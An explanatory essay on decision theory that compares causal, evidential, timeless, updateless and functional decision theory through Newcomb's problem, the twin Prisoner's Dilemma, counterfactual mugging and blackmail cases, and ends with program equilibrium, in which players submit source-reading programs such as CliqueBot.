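# Timeless Decision Theory, Partial Self-Revelation and Causal Decision Theory

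## What are correlated decisions, and what does causal decision theory say about them?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when the result depends partly on things the agent does not know. Game theory covers cases where those things include other agents' choices. In most textbook problems, you can treat everybody else's choice as a fact about your surroundings and work out your own best reply. This approach becomes awkward when the agents think alike. Two people with the same habits of reasoning, facing the same problem with the same information, will tend to reach the same answer even if they never meet. Their decisions are correlated, meaning that they tend to match or to differ in some regular way, although neither causes the other.

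Philosophers have disagreed since 1969 about whether a rational agent should take that kind of correlation into account. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act with the highest expected value given that she chooses it. Timeless and updateless decision theory are later attempts to improve on both.

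### Expected utility, evidential and causal

Both rules start from expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it, and an act's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who decides not to study for an exam because studying would be wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Suppose that passing has a utility of 100, the effort of studying has a utility of −10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 40% to 90%. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100 = 40.

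So the probabilities in the sum have to depend on the act. CDT and EDT differ over what sort of dependence counts. EDT uses ordinary conditional probability:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here S runs over the possible states of the world, P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A, and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S. In words: suppose you learned that you had done A, ask how likely each state would then be, and average the utilities with those weights. The formula for CDT looks almost the same:

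U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about might depend causally on what she does now. Joyce (2009) uses the term in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, and it goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. P(K) is not conditional on A, so the agent holds fixed her opinion about everything her act cannot affect while she compares her options.

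*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses another notation, which makes the difference easy to see. With D for the decision and U for utility, EDT maximises E[U | D = d], and CDT maximises E[U | do(D = d)]. The "do" means that the decision is set from outside, which removes the influence of whatever would normally have caused it. Conditioning on the decision leaves that influence in place.

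For the exam this makes no difference, since studying is correlated with passing only because it helps you pass. But one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If you toss a coin of unknown bias and it lands heads, you have some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but the first toss doesn't affect the second.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two formulas disagree comes from the physicist William Newcomb. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophy. You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. You know that a predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice, and that it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted you would take that box alone.

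| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be the probability that the forecast is right, whichever choice you make, and count a dollar as one unit of utility. Under EDT:

- one box: p × 1,000,000
- two boxes: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000

The first line is larger whenever p is above 0.5005. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000. If it is right 50.05% of the time, barely better than chance, they are equal. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived the general threshold, (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. He also showed that the predictor can be better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other, since only the average of the two accuracies matters.

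To evaluate the same choice under CDT, let m be your probability that the million is in the box. Taking one box has an expected utility of m × 1,000,000, and taking both has an expected utility of m × 1,000,000 + 1,000. The value of m is the same in both cases because the predictor has finished and nothing you do now can move the money. Taking both boxes is therefore better by $1,000, however accurate the predictor is.

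The usual objection to causal decision theory is that people who take one box end up rich and people who take two do not. Causal decision theorists grant this, but reply that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrational people, and that anyone who left with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. The objection compares what different kinds of people earn, while the reply compares what one person could earn from each choice, given what is already in the boxes. The puzzle doesn't settle which comparison a theory of rational choice should make. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favored taking two boxes and 31% favored taking one.

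### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation devised a game that raises a similar difficulty with two ordinary players and no predictor. Albert Tucker later added the story about two prisoners. Each player chooses once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists your payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
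| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning it gives you more whatever the other player does. The other player is in the same position, so two players who follow dominance get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

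Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

A player can also use a mixed strategy, which is a choice made at random with stated odds, such as "cooperate with probability 0.3". Suppose you cooperate with probability x and the other player independently cooperates with probability y. Averaged over the four cells, your expected payoff is 1 − x + 2y. This falls as x rises, whatever y is, so you do best to set x at zero, and mixing adds no new equilibrium. If both players use the same x, each expects 1 + x, so the best common policy is to cooperate for certain.

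### Playing against a twin

Suppose now that the other player reasons exactly as you do, and that you both know it. Philosophers call this the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where "twin" means a psychological duplicate, not a sibling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that real twins cooperate in this game more often than strangers, but there is no sign that they do so because of the reasoning that follows.

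The argument for cooperating is that you and your twin will almost certainly do the same thing. The realistic outcomes are therefore 2 each if you both cooperate and 1 each if you both defect, and 2 is better.

Causal decision theorists argue that you should defect against your twin. The two of you sit in separate rooms and no signal passes between you, so your act has no influence on what your twin does. Whether your twin cooperates or defects, you get exactly 1 more by defecting. This reasoning doesn't use the probability that the two of you match, so it is the same even if a match is certain. A friend who wanted only that you earn as much as possible, and who had seen your twin's choice, would hope that you defect whichever choice she saw. You know this without seeing the choice yourself, so it would be odd to go against what she would want. Cooperating would be welcome evidence about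 your twin, but it would not make your twin any more cooperative. Lewis accepted the conclusion without reservation. He thought it rational to defect however alike the two players are, and however sure they may be of deciding alike.

If the argument has a weak point, it is the claim that you would have earned more by acting otherwise. When two perfect duplicates both cooperate, the causal decision theorist holds that each could have earned 3 by defecting. But then one would have defected while the other cooperated, and by assumption perfect duplicates always act alike. The causal decision theorist replies that every decision involves comparing the act you perform with acts you don't, so a comparison isn't flawed just because one of the acts never happens. I think this reply is fair, but it leaves open what else we should imagine changing when we imagine the act changing. The later theories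 start from that question.

EDT and CDT disagree on this table when the other player's choice is more than 3/4 likely to match yours. Let q be the probability of a match, whichever choice you make. Given that you cooperate, you expect q × 2 + (1 − q) × 0 = 2q. Given that you defect, you expect q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q. Cooperation has the higher conditional expected value when 2q > 3 − 2q, or q > 3/4. Under CDT, the probability that the other player cooperates is some fixed number y. Cooperating is then worth 2y and defecting is worth 1 + 2y, so CDT recommends defecting whatever the value of q.

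The figure of 3/4 comes from the same formula as the Newcomb threshold. Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems, with each player's choice serving as the forecast that decides whether the other gets the large prize. On this table the large prize is 2 and the small one is 1, so r is 1/2 and (1 + r)/2 is 3/4. Some philosophers, including Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, maintain that the two puzzles differ in important ways, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Two players must be much more alike to match 75% of the time than 50.05% of the time, and chance can keep even identical players below 75%. If you and your twin each decide by flipping a separate fair coin, you match only half the time, and defection is the better choice under both rules.

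### Where correlations come from

The number q records how often two decisions match and leaves out why. There are at least three possible reasons.

One is a common cause. In the smoking lesion problem, a standard example from an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, cancer. An agent who enjoys smoking and applies the simple EDT formula abstains, because smoking would be bad news about her arteries. Under CDT she smokes, since abstaining cannot remove a lesion. Most people side with CDT here, and so do Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, who nevertheless want an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. (Some defenders of EDT reply that the agent can feel her own craving, and that once she has taken it into account the act of smoking is no further evidence of anything.)

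Prediction is another source of correlation, because the predictor forms a picture of how you decide and acts on it. Lewis pointed out that the prediction need not come before your choice, as long as your choice cannot affect it. He also said that the best way to predict your choice would be to build a replica of you, place it in a replica of your situation, and watch what it does.

Decisions can also match because they are two runs of one computation. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Once you have seen one return 7336 for 6288 + 1048, you can be confident that the other will too. The calculators may have a common ancestor, but they would still agree if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently and each built one. The philosopher Leslie (1991) imagined an exact double of himself in another half of the universe,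 who throws a stone whenever he does. He called this relation "quasi-causing" and held that it is just as good as actual causing for getting things done.

These sources of correlation overlap. A predictor who simulates you is running your computation, and twins with identical source code got that code from somewhere, so their similarity also has a common cause. MacDermott and colleagues show that how we classify such twins depends on what we mean by changing a policy (a complete plan that specifies what to do after each possible observation). Changing what the code produces on one machine leaves the other machine unaffected, while changing what it produces wherever it runs changes both twins. A causal decision theorist counts only the physical, single-machine change, so she gives no weight to any of the three correlations, whereas the simple EDT formula gives weight to all of them.

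Unlike the other two cases, a prediction requires someone to find out something about you and respond to it, which matters for games. A smoker's habit goes along with her illness even if nobody examines her, and your twin can match you knowing only that the two of you are alike. Ordinary agents predict and respond to one another all the time, though less successfully than the predictor. The philosopher David Gauthier called players "transparent" if others can see their intentions completely. Nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we are at least "translucent", since we often predict one another correctly. Firms and countries that have to deliberate in public may be more transparent than individuals.

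So far, the other player has seen nothing of how you choose. Suppose he can see part of it before he moves, such as a rule you follow or some lines of your program. What you let him see can now causally influence what he does, but you can still change the hidden part without his noticing. Does this allow players to reach the payoff of 2 that two causal decision theorists in separate rooms forgo? If it does, what keeps either of them from appearing cooperative and then defecting to get 3?

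## How do timeless and updateless decision theory choose when decisions are correlated?

A causal decision theorist imagines her own act changing while everything the act does not cause stays as it is. An agent using timeless decision theory (TDT) treats her decision as the output of a computation, and asks what would follow if that computation had a different output wherever anyone runs it or predicts it. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she also picks the complete policy that looked best before she observed anything. An agent could accept TDT's treatment of her decision without UDT's way of choosing a policy, and in some problems the two theories lead to different choices.

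### A node for an unknown answer

Yudkowsky built TDT using causal graphs. A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The rule for evidence in these graphs is that if neither of two events affects the other, and you already know everything that caused them, you should learn nothing new about one from seeing how the other turned out. For example, if a friend posts the same number to two cities and you have seen the number, you learn nothing more about what is in one envelope by opening the other.

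Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, pointed out that arithmetic breaks this rule. In his example, one calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune, and both are set to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor, so you know the complete physical state of both machines. A trustworthy source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but you haven't done the multiplication, so you give each answer a probability of 50%. Under the rule, the two displays are independent given what you know about the machines, so the chance that both show 669,186 should be 25%, but it is clearly 50%. You might pay a dollar for a bet that wins $10 if the Mongolian machine shows 669,186, but you wouldn't pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if it shows 669,186 and the one on Neptune shows 669,168.

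You already have all the physical facts, but you don't know the answer to the multiplication. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the answer, with an arrow to each display. Nobody can observe this node directly, but you can learn its value by looking at either display or by doing the multiplication yourself. He argues that, for inference, uncertainty about the answer behaves just like uncertainty about an ordinary common cause. He says he isn't claiming that numbers float in space and push electrons.

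### The procedure

An agent who is still deliberating is in the same position with respect to her own decision, because she is running a computation whose output she doesn't yet know. So her decision gets its own node.

1. Draw the causal graph of the situation.
2. Add a node for the output of the computation that the agent is running in order to decide.
3. Draw an arrow from that node to her own act, to the act of every copy of her, and to every prediction that someone makes by working out what she will do.
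4. Fill in what she knows about the starting state of her computation, so that her choice carries no further news about whatever made her the way she is.
5. Set the node to each available option in turn, follow the arrows, and work out the expected utility.
6. Choose the option with the highest value.

In symbols, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) gives the rule as choosing the act A that maximises

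Σ u(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

The sum runs over possible outcomes O, and the boxed arrow stands for "if it were the case that …, then it would be the case that …". "Setting" a node is the same operation as the "do" in the formula for CDT. A CDT agent sets the node for her physical act, whereas a TDT agent sets the node one step before it.

To apply this to Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy him. They put the copy in an identical room, play it a recording which announces that the opaque box is already full or already empty, and see which boxes it takes. They fill the real box accordingly. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears the same recording and makes his choice. Nothing he does at 8 a.m. can physically affect the box, so the case keeps the feature that causal decision theorists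 rely on. The graph has these links:

- output of Andy's computation → Andy's act at 8 a.m.
- output of Andy's computation → the copy's act → contents of the opaque box

If the output is set to "one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters put $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and Andy leaves with that amount. If it is set to "both boxes", the opaque box is empty and he leaves with $1,000. Andy therefore takes one box.

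If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the arrow to the prediction carries a probability, and the two options are worth $990,000 and $11,000, as under EDT. A TDT agent reaches these figures by following the arrow, while an EDT agent uses the correlation. Yudkowsky justifies the arrow's direction by observing that if Andy had been different, the predictor would have made a different forecast, but a different forecast would not have changed Andy. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc", because causal graphs were not designed to represent loose relations between pieces of mathematics.

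In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, one node has arrows to both players' acts. If its output is "cooperate", both cooperate and you get 2; if it is "defect", both defect and you get 1. The comparison leaves out the payoffs of 3 and 0, because they would require one computation to have two different outputs.

Yudkowsky objects that followers of CDT use one model for other people and another for themselves. Bob, a causal decision theorist, has watched a thousand games. When he sees a player take only the opaque box, he readily predicts that it holds a million dollars. But when his own turn comes, he treats the contents as unrelated to his choice. If the box has been full in 63 games out of 100, Bob might even take both boxes and place a $100 side bet, at five to one, that the box is full, which he would lose.

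As Yudkowsky grants, Bob can avoid this mistake if he knows in advance that he will take both boxes, because he will then expect an empty box and refuse the bet. The two sides still disagree about what Bob would have found if he had taken one box. Yudkowsky says Bob should try it once and see. The causal decision theorist replies that the fair test is for an outside force, unknown to the predictor, to push the "one box" button for him, in which case he would get nothing. No experiment can settle this, because the dispute concerns acts that nobody performed, and Yudkowsky accepts that TDT is as unfalsifiable as its rivals on this point.

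### Solomon's problem

A TDT agent who cared about every correlation would act like someone following the simple EDT formula. The test case is Solomon's problem, which is named after a version about King Solomon and has the same structure as the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky's version, a gene called CGTA makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which gives some protection against the abscesses. The table shows how many people die of an abscess.

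| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing gum is better in both rows. But suppose that 95% of chewers and only 5% of non-chewers have the gene. Then about 85% of chewers and 15% of non-chewers die, so the simple EDT formula favours giving up gum.

A TDT agent chews. Her computation has an arrow to her act but not to her genes, so setting its output to "chew" or "don't chew" doesn't change the probability g that she has the gene. Chewing lowers her chance of death by 0.10 × g + 0.03 × (1 − g), which is between 3 and 10 percentage points.

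The gene does influence what she decides. Yudkowsky accounts for this by supposing that people with the gene run one decision computation and people without it run another. The gene then determines which computation a person runs but doesn't affect what either computation outputs, just as buying a particular calculator doesn't affect what 678 × 987 comes to. If the carriers' computation output "don't chew", all the carriers would avoid gum, more of them would die, and avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene. The thought "if I'd avoided gum, I probably wouldn't have the gene" requires your decision to change while the same computation keeps producing the old answer in every other carrier.

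A good predictor's forecast and your genes can both correlate with your choice, but only the forecast depends on what your computation would output.

Solomon's problem is still an awkward test, because if everyone followed CDT, everyone who had read the research would chew gum and the correlation would vanish. The story only works if the agent is unlike the people in the statistics. Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to drop the smoking lesion for this reason and offer a cleaner case, in which a perfectly reliable predictor finds out whether your house has termites that would cost you $1,000,000. She sends you a letter demanding $1,000, but only if you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay.

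An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because given the letter, paying means that there are no termites. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. If t is the probability of having them, an agent who would pay expects to lose t × $1,000,000 plus (1 − t) × $1,000, while an agent who would refuse expects to lose only t × $1,000,000. Better self-knowledge doesn't help the EDT agent, as it perhaps does with the smoking lesion, because she pays even if she has perfect insight into her own motives. Setting the output of the computation gives the right answer, because it changes the cases in which the letter arrives but not whether there are termites.

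### Choosing before looking

In TDT as described so far, the agent first updates on what she has observed and then sets the node. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) proposes leaving out the first step. The agent is a program, S, that receives a string containing all her memories and sensory data and returns another string as her decision. The world is also a program, and it calls S at certain points. The agent looks for where the world program calls S with the input she has received, and for anything else that depends logically on what S returns. She then picks the output that leads to the best run of the whole program. If she is unsure which program describes the world, she gives each candidate a weight, which observations never lower to zero.

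Counterfactual mugging illustrates the difference. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed heads. In Dai's version you start with $100.

| Policy | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
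| Refuse if asked | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The coin has landed heads and Omega is asking for the money. A UDT agent pays because the policy of paying averages $5,050. She knows the coin landed heads, but she gives the tails branch its original weight when she compares policies.

An agent who follows TDT as stated in Yudkowsky's 2009 post refuses to pay. The probabilities in his formula are conditional on what the agent knows about the rest of the universe, which now includes how the coin landed. With tails ruled out, setting her output to "pay" leaves her with $0, and setting it to "refuse" leaves her with $100. Even if she is quite sure that Omega has an accurate model of her, its prediction earns her nothing in the only branch she still counts. CDT and EDT agents refuse too. In the same post, Yudkowsky said that TDT still had open problems, and that Dai and Vladimir Nesov might have solved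 one of them with the updateless approach.

Omega doesn't have to be infallible. Suppose it predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability a. Paying then yields 50 + 5,000a on average and refusing yields 5,100 − 5,000a, so paying is better on average whenever a is above 0.505.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because her policy can specify a different action for each observation. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability of red, and she scores higher the more accurate she is. She never revises the weights on the possible orders of drawing. But the policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, so after one red ball she says 4/9, just as an ordinary Bayesian would. Updateless and Bayesian agents choose differently only when what happens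 in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another, as Omega's payment does.

Dai's 2009 proposal chose the best output for the input actually received, which he later saw wasn't enough. Suppose someone copies you and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if the choices differ. Copy 1 has no reason to prefer A to B unless she knows what copy 2 will do, and vice versa. If they break the tie in the same way, they get nothing. In February 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent chooses a whole table that assigns an output to each input. The table "A if labelled 1, B if labelled 2" is worth $10 to each copy. Both can arrive at it, as long as they have the same way of choosing between it and "B if labelled 1, A if labelled 2".

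### Functional decision theory

The version that most philosophers know is functional decision theory (FDT). Yudkowsky and Soares write it so as to bring out the likeness to CDT:

- a CDT agent who has observed x picks the a that maximises E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]
- an FDT agent who has observed x picks the a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

V is the value of the outcome, P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph of what depends on what. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision function for those inputs. The idea of intervening on that output comes from TDT, and the treatment of the observation x comes from UDT. The FDT agent uses her observation to pick out which node to set, rather than conditioning on it. What she would do on seeing a full box and what she would do on seeing an empty box are separate nodes.

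The effect is clearest when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large one only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind when you see the large box full. When it is full, CDT and EDT agents take both boxes. An FDT agent takes only the large one, because with a 99% reliable predictor that policy is worth about $990,000, while the policy of taking both is worth $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a choice among acts to keep the formulas short, but they prefer a version that chooses among policies, which they say matters in some problems with several agents.

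FDT therefore combines two ideas that can be held separately. In the mechanised causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues, each ordinary variable has a second node for the rule that sets its value. For a decision, that rule is the agent's policy. An agent who intervenes on her policy instead of her act, but counts only the causal effects of that change, will choose as if she had committed in advance. She will still defect if her twin can't see the commitment. She cooperates only if she also treats the twin's policy as following logically from her own.

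### Agents who are similar but not identical

A TDT agent can easily reason about exact copies of itself, but such copies are rare. With any other agent, it needs to know when their two decisions count as outputs of one computation.

Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm from a computation. "Multiply" is an algorithm whose output depends on its input, while "678 × 987" is a computation with exactly one output. Two players with identical source code are running the same algorithm, but if one has learned something the other hasn't, they are running different computations and may well decide differently.

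However, decisions can be correlated even when the processes behind them differ in many ways. When the young Gauss's teacher told him to add the numbers from 1 to 100, he used a shortcut that was bound to give the same answer, 5,050, as adding them one at a time. A predictor can likewise predict Andy's choice correctly without simulating every neuron. She might simulate him in rooms with walls of every colour except green, find that he takes one box in 999 rooms out of 1,000, and be confident that the Andy in the green room will too. The names can also differ. When Mary asks whether Mary should chew gum and Norman asks whether Norman should, each is asking "should I?", and Yudkowsky treats their answers as coming from a single computation.

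So the programs' code can be quite different, as long as their outputs are related in the circumstances that matter. Dai lists several relations that would do, including a program that always returns what S returns, one that agrees with S on only some inputs, and one that returns just the first part of S's output. The outputs can also be opposites. If the other player's program reliably does the opposite of yours, outputting "cooperate" gets you 0 and outputting "defect" gets you 3, so you should defect.

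Most real cases are less tidy, and you will have only some probability that the other player's reasoning is tied to yours. Call it s. With probability 1 − s his choice is independent of yours, and he then cooperates with some probability y. On the payoffs used so far:

- cooperating is worth 2 × (s + (1 − s) × y)
- defecting is worth 1 + 2 × (1 − s) × y

The difference is 2s − 1, so you should cooperate if s is above one half, whatever y is. In Newcomb's problem, the same calculation gives a threshold of one in a thousand. A TDT agent will therefore take one box even if she only slightly suspects that the predictor is modelling her, but she won't cooperate in this Prisoner's Dilemma unless the other player is more likely than not to be reasoning as she does. For two people who have only read the same book on decision theory, that probability may be well below one half.

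You can't infer s from how often you and another player have matched in the past, because you may have matched for reasons unrelated to a shared computation. If you both cooperate with everyone out of habit, you match every time, but your deliberation now might still have no bearing on the other player's. In a 2009 post, Yudkowsky wrote that TDT didn't yet handle computations that are "uncertainly correlated" with one another, or computations that reason about others without simulating them.

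Yudkowsky pointed out in the discussion under his post that you can't escape the correlation by reasoning that only a few players think exactly as you do, so your defection implies few others. If every small group reasons this way, the small groups together make up one large correlated group. Adding noise to your decision to make it less like the others' doesn't help either, because the other players have the same motive to add noise.

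A TDT agent may do worse than an opponent that uses a different decision theory. Dai described a contest in which you submit a program to play among TDT programs that are told what you submitted. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. If you submit a CDT program, each TDT program assigns equal probability to facing yours or another TDT program. Its expected payoff from cooperating is 2.5, the average of 5 and 0. If it defects, its opponent will too, and it gets 1. It therefore cooperates, and your program defects and gets 6. You would have got 5 by submitting a TDT program.

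Yudkowsky replied that he had designed TDT for problems in which the payoff depends on what you decide, whereas here the other programs respond to how you reach that decision. He added that the TDT programs might do better to defect against anyone who submits a CDT program, so that nobody has a reason to submit one. But this raises the question of whose policy is fixed first, which he left open.

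TDT and UDT can disagree when the players' positions differ. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two twins can give up 1 to let the other gain 3. The other twin has no choice to make, and each cares only about her own payoff. A TDT agent who knows she is the one choosing keeps the 1, because nobody is making a matching choice that would benefit her. A UDT agent gives it up, because before the toss the policy of giving had an expected value of ½(−1) + ½(3) = 1, and the policy of keeping had an expected value of 0.

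If there is no coin, and a UDT agent has always been the one who can give, she has to decide whether there is some earlier standpoint from which she might have been the other player, and what probability to give that possibility. UDT doesn't settle either question. Neither arises in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, so that game is a favorable example for both TDT and UDT.

### If the computation had a different output

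The procedure depends on a "what if" that is hard to make sense of. If a program cooperates on a certain input, it does so as a matter of logic, and there is no possible world in which it defects. Supposing that it defects therefore leads to a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, so it is unclear what "if it had defected" should imply about the twin, the predictor or anything else.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an operation that takes a logical statement, true or false, and returns the world as it would be if the statement held, but they concede that they don't know how to define one satisfactorily. So they assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on the output of her decision function. They call the question of how to construct such a graph perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. CDT has an advantage here, since there are well-developed methods for discovering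 causal structure by observation and experiment.

They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. An agent needs only enough of that ability to see how a predictor's forecast would differ if her own output did. Yudkowsky adds that every deliberating agent imagines impossible things, because she considers options she won't take. On his account, the TDT agent doesn't yet know which of her imagined worlds are impossible, whereas the CDT agent imagines a world she can already see is impossible, in which two faithful runs of the same computation give different outputs.

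The agent also cannot avoid the problem by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function. The predictor is modelling the function she actually uses, so to imagine a different forecast she would have to imagine that function behaving differently, which is the original question again.

These replies are convincing for exact copies, because any adequate account of logical counterfactuals will imply that if this computation had returned "defect", a perfect copy of it would have too. They are much less convincing for agents who are merely similar. There you need to know how much of the other player's reasoning changes along with yours, and there is no agreed way to find out.

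### Paying for nothing

The other objection applies to UDT and FDT but mostly not to TDT. When Omega asks for $100, the coin has already landed heads, and the agent pays even though she knows she will never receive the $10,000. A TDT agent in the ordinary Newcomb problem is not in this position, because she doesn't know what is in the box when she chooses.

Larger sums make the cost look worse. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a blackmailer starts a program that will publish a secret, at a cost to you of $1,000,000, unless you send her $1,000. She does this only if she predicts that you will pay. An FDT agent follows a policy of refusing. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, that policy loses $900 on average, while a policy of paying loses $1,000. But an FDT agent who has received the blackmail letter knows that the blackmailer has made this mistake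 about her, and she still refuses, losing $1,000,000 to avoid paying $1,000.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed FDT in 2018, objected to this. If you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer a dollar, he thinks you should obviously pay, because someone has already blackmailed you and you can no longer avoid that, even if blackmailers leave refusers alone. In *Can You Control the Past?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith is persuaded that what a deterministic twin does is in some sense up to you, but he is uneasy about accepting losses that you already know will gain you nothing.

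Yudkowsky and Soares answer that agents who refuse hardly ever receive the letter. They also point out that CDT and EDT agents would pay to be bound in advance to refuse, and argue that if it's rational to bind yourself to an act, it should be rational to perform it without being bound. Schwarz can accept all of this except the last step. He can agree that it's better to be a person who refuses, and even that you should take a pill to become one, and still deny that refusing is sensible once you have the letter. The two sides disagree about whether the best act follows from the best policy, and citing refusers' average winnings assumes that it does.

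An agent who judges policies from an earlier standpoint must also decide how far back to go. She could use what she knew this morning, at birth, or before she knew anything about the world she lives in. Dai suggested, as a default, weighing every mathematical structure. The earlier the standpoint, the more branches she may have to accept losses for, even though she knows they are not her own.

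## What does an agent gain when others can read its whole program?

A timeless decision theorist cooperates with her twin because she treats both choices as the output of one computation, and neither twin has to see the other. Game theorists found another way for two players to get 2 each in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they don't think alike. Each player hands over a complete program for making the choice, and each program can read the other before it acts.

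### The program game

In a program game, the players submit programs instead of moves. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect", and the two moves determine the payoffs as before. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player can gain by submitting a different program. It is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which each player's move is to choose a program.

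Several people invented this idea. In the 1980s Ken Binmore considered games in which idealised computers begin by exchanging complete descriptions of themselves, although he still thought it irrational to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) with the first program that cooperates in this setting. Ariel Rubinstein published it again in 1998, as did Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 in the paper that named program equilibrium.

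The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, because nobody can get more than 1 against DefectBot. So mutual defection remains possible when the players can read each other's code. But defecting no longer dominates, because the other player's program reads yours and may respond to it. In the ordinary game, his move stays the same when you switch to defection, so you gain 1.

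### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The program that McAfee and Howard found compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical, character for character, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. It needs access to its own text, which is possible because programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own source code.

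Suppose the other player has submitted CliqueBot. If you submit CliqueBot too, both programs cooperate and you get 2. If you submit anything else, his program defects, and you get 1 if yours defects and 0 if it cooperates. So CliqueBot is your best choice, and by the same reasoning it is his. You can't get 3, because your program would have to defect while his cooperates, and CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which cooperate back.

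The cooperation is fragile for the same reason. If one of the two programs contains an extra comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips, both programs defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that they also defect if one player writes the program in Python and the other writes it in C++. The players therefore have to agree on an exact text beforehand, and nothing in the game helps them agree. If each picks at random from 100 equally good versions, they match one time in a hundred and have an expected payoff of 1.01 each, barely more than they get from mutual defection.

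Giving the program a list of acceptable texts would require you to work out in advance which ones cooperate with it, and you would always leave out some harmless variant that someone has written.

### Which payoffs programs can sustain

Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes that players can reach with programs of this kind. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz each proved a folk theorem for program games, which describes all the payoffs available in equilibrium. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), programs can sustain any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of the players' strategies, including mixed ones, can produce them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold her to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that amount is 1, because a player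 who defects always gets at least 1.

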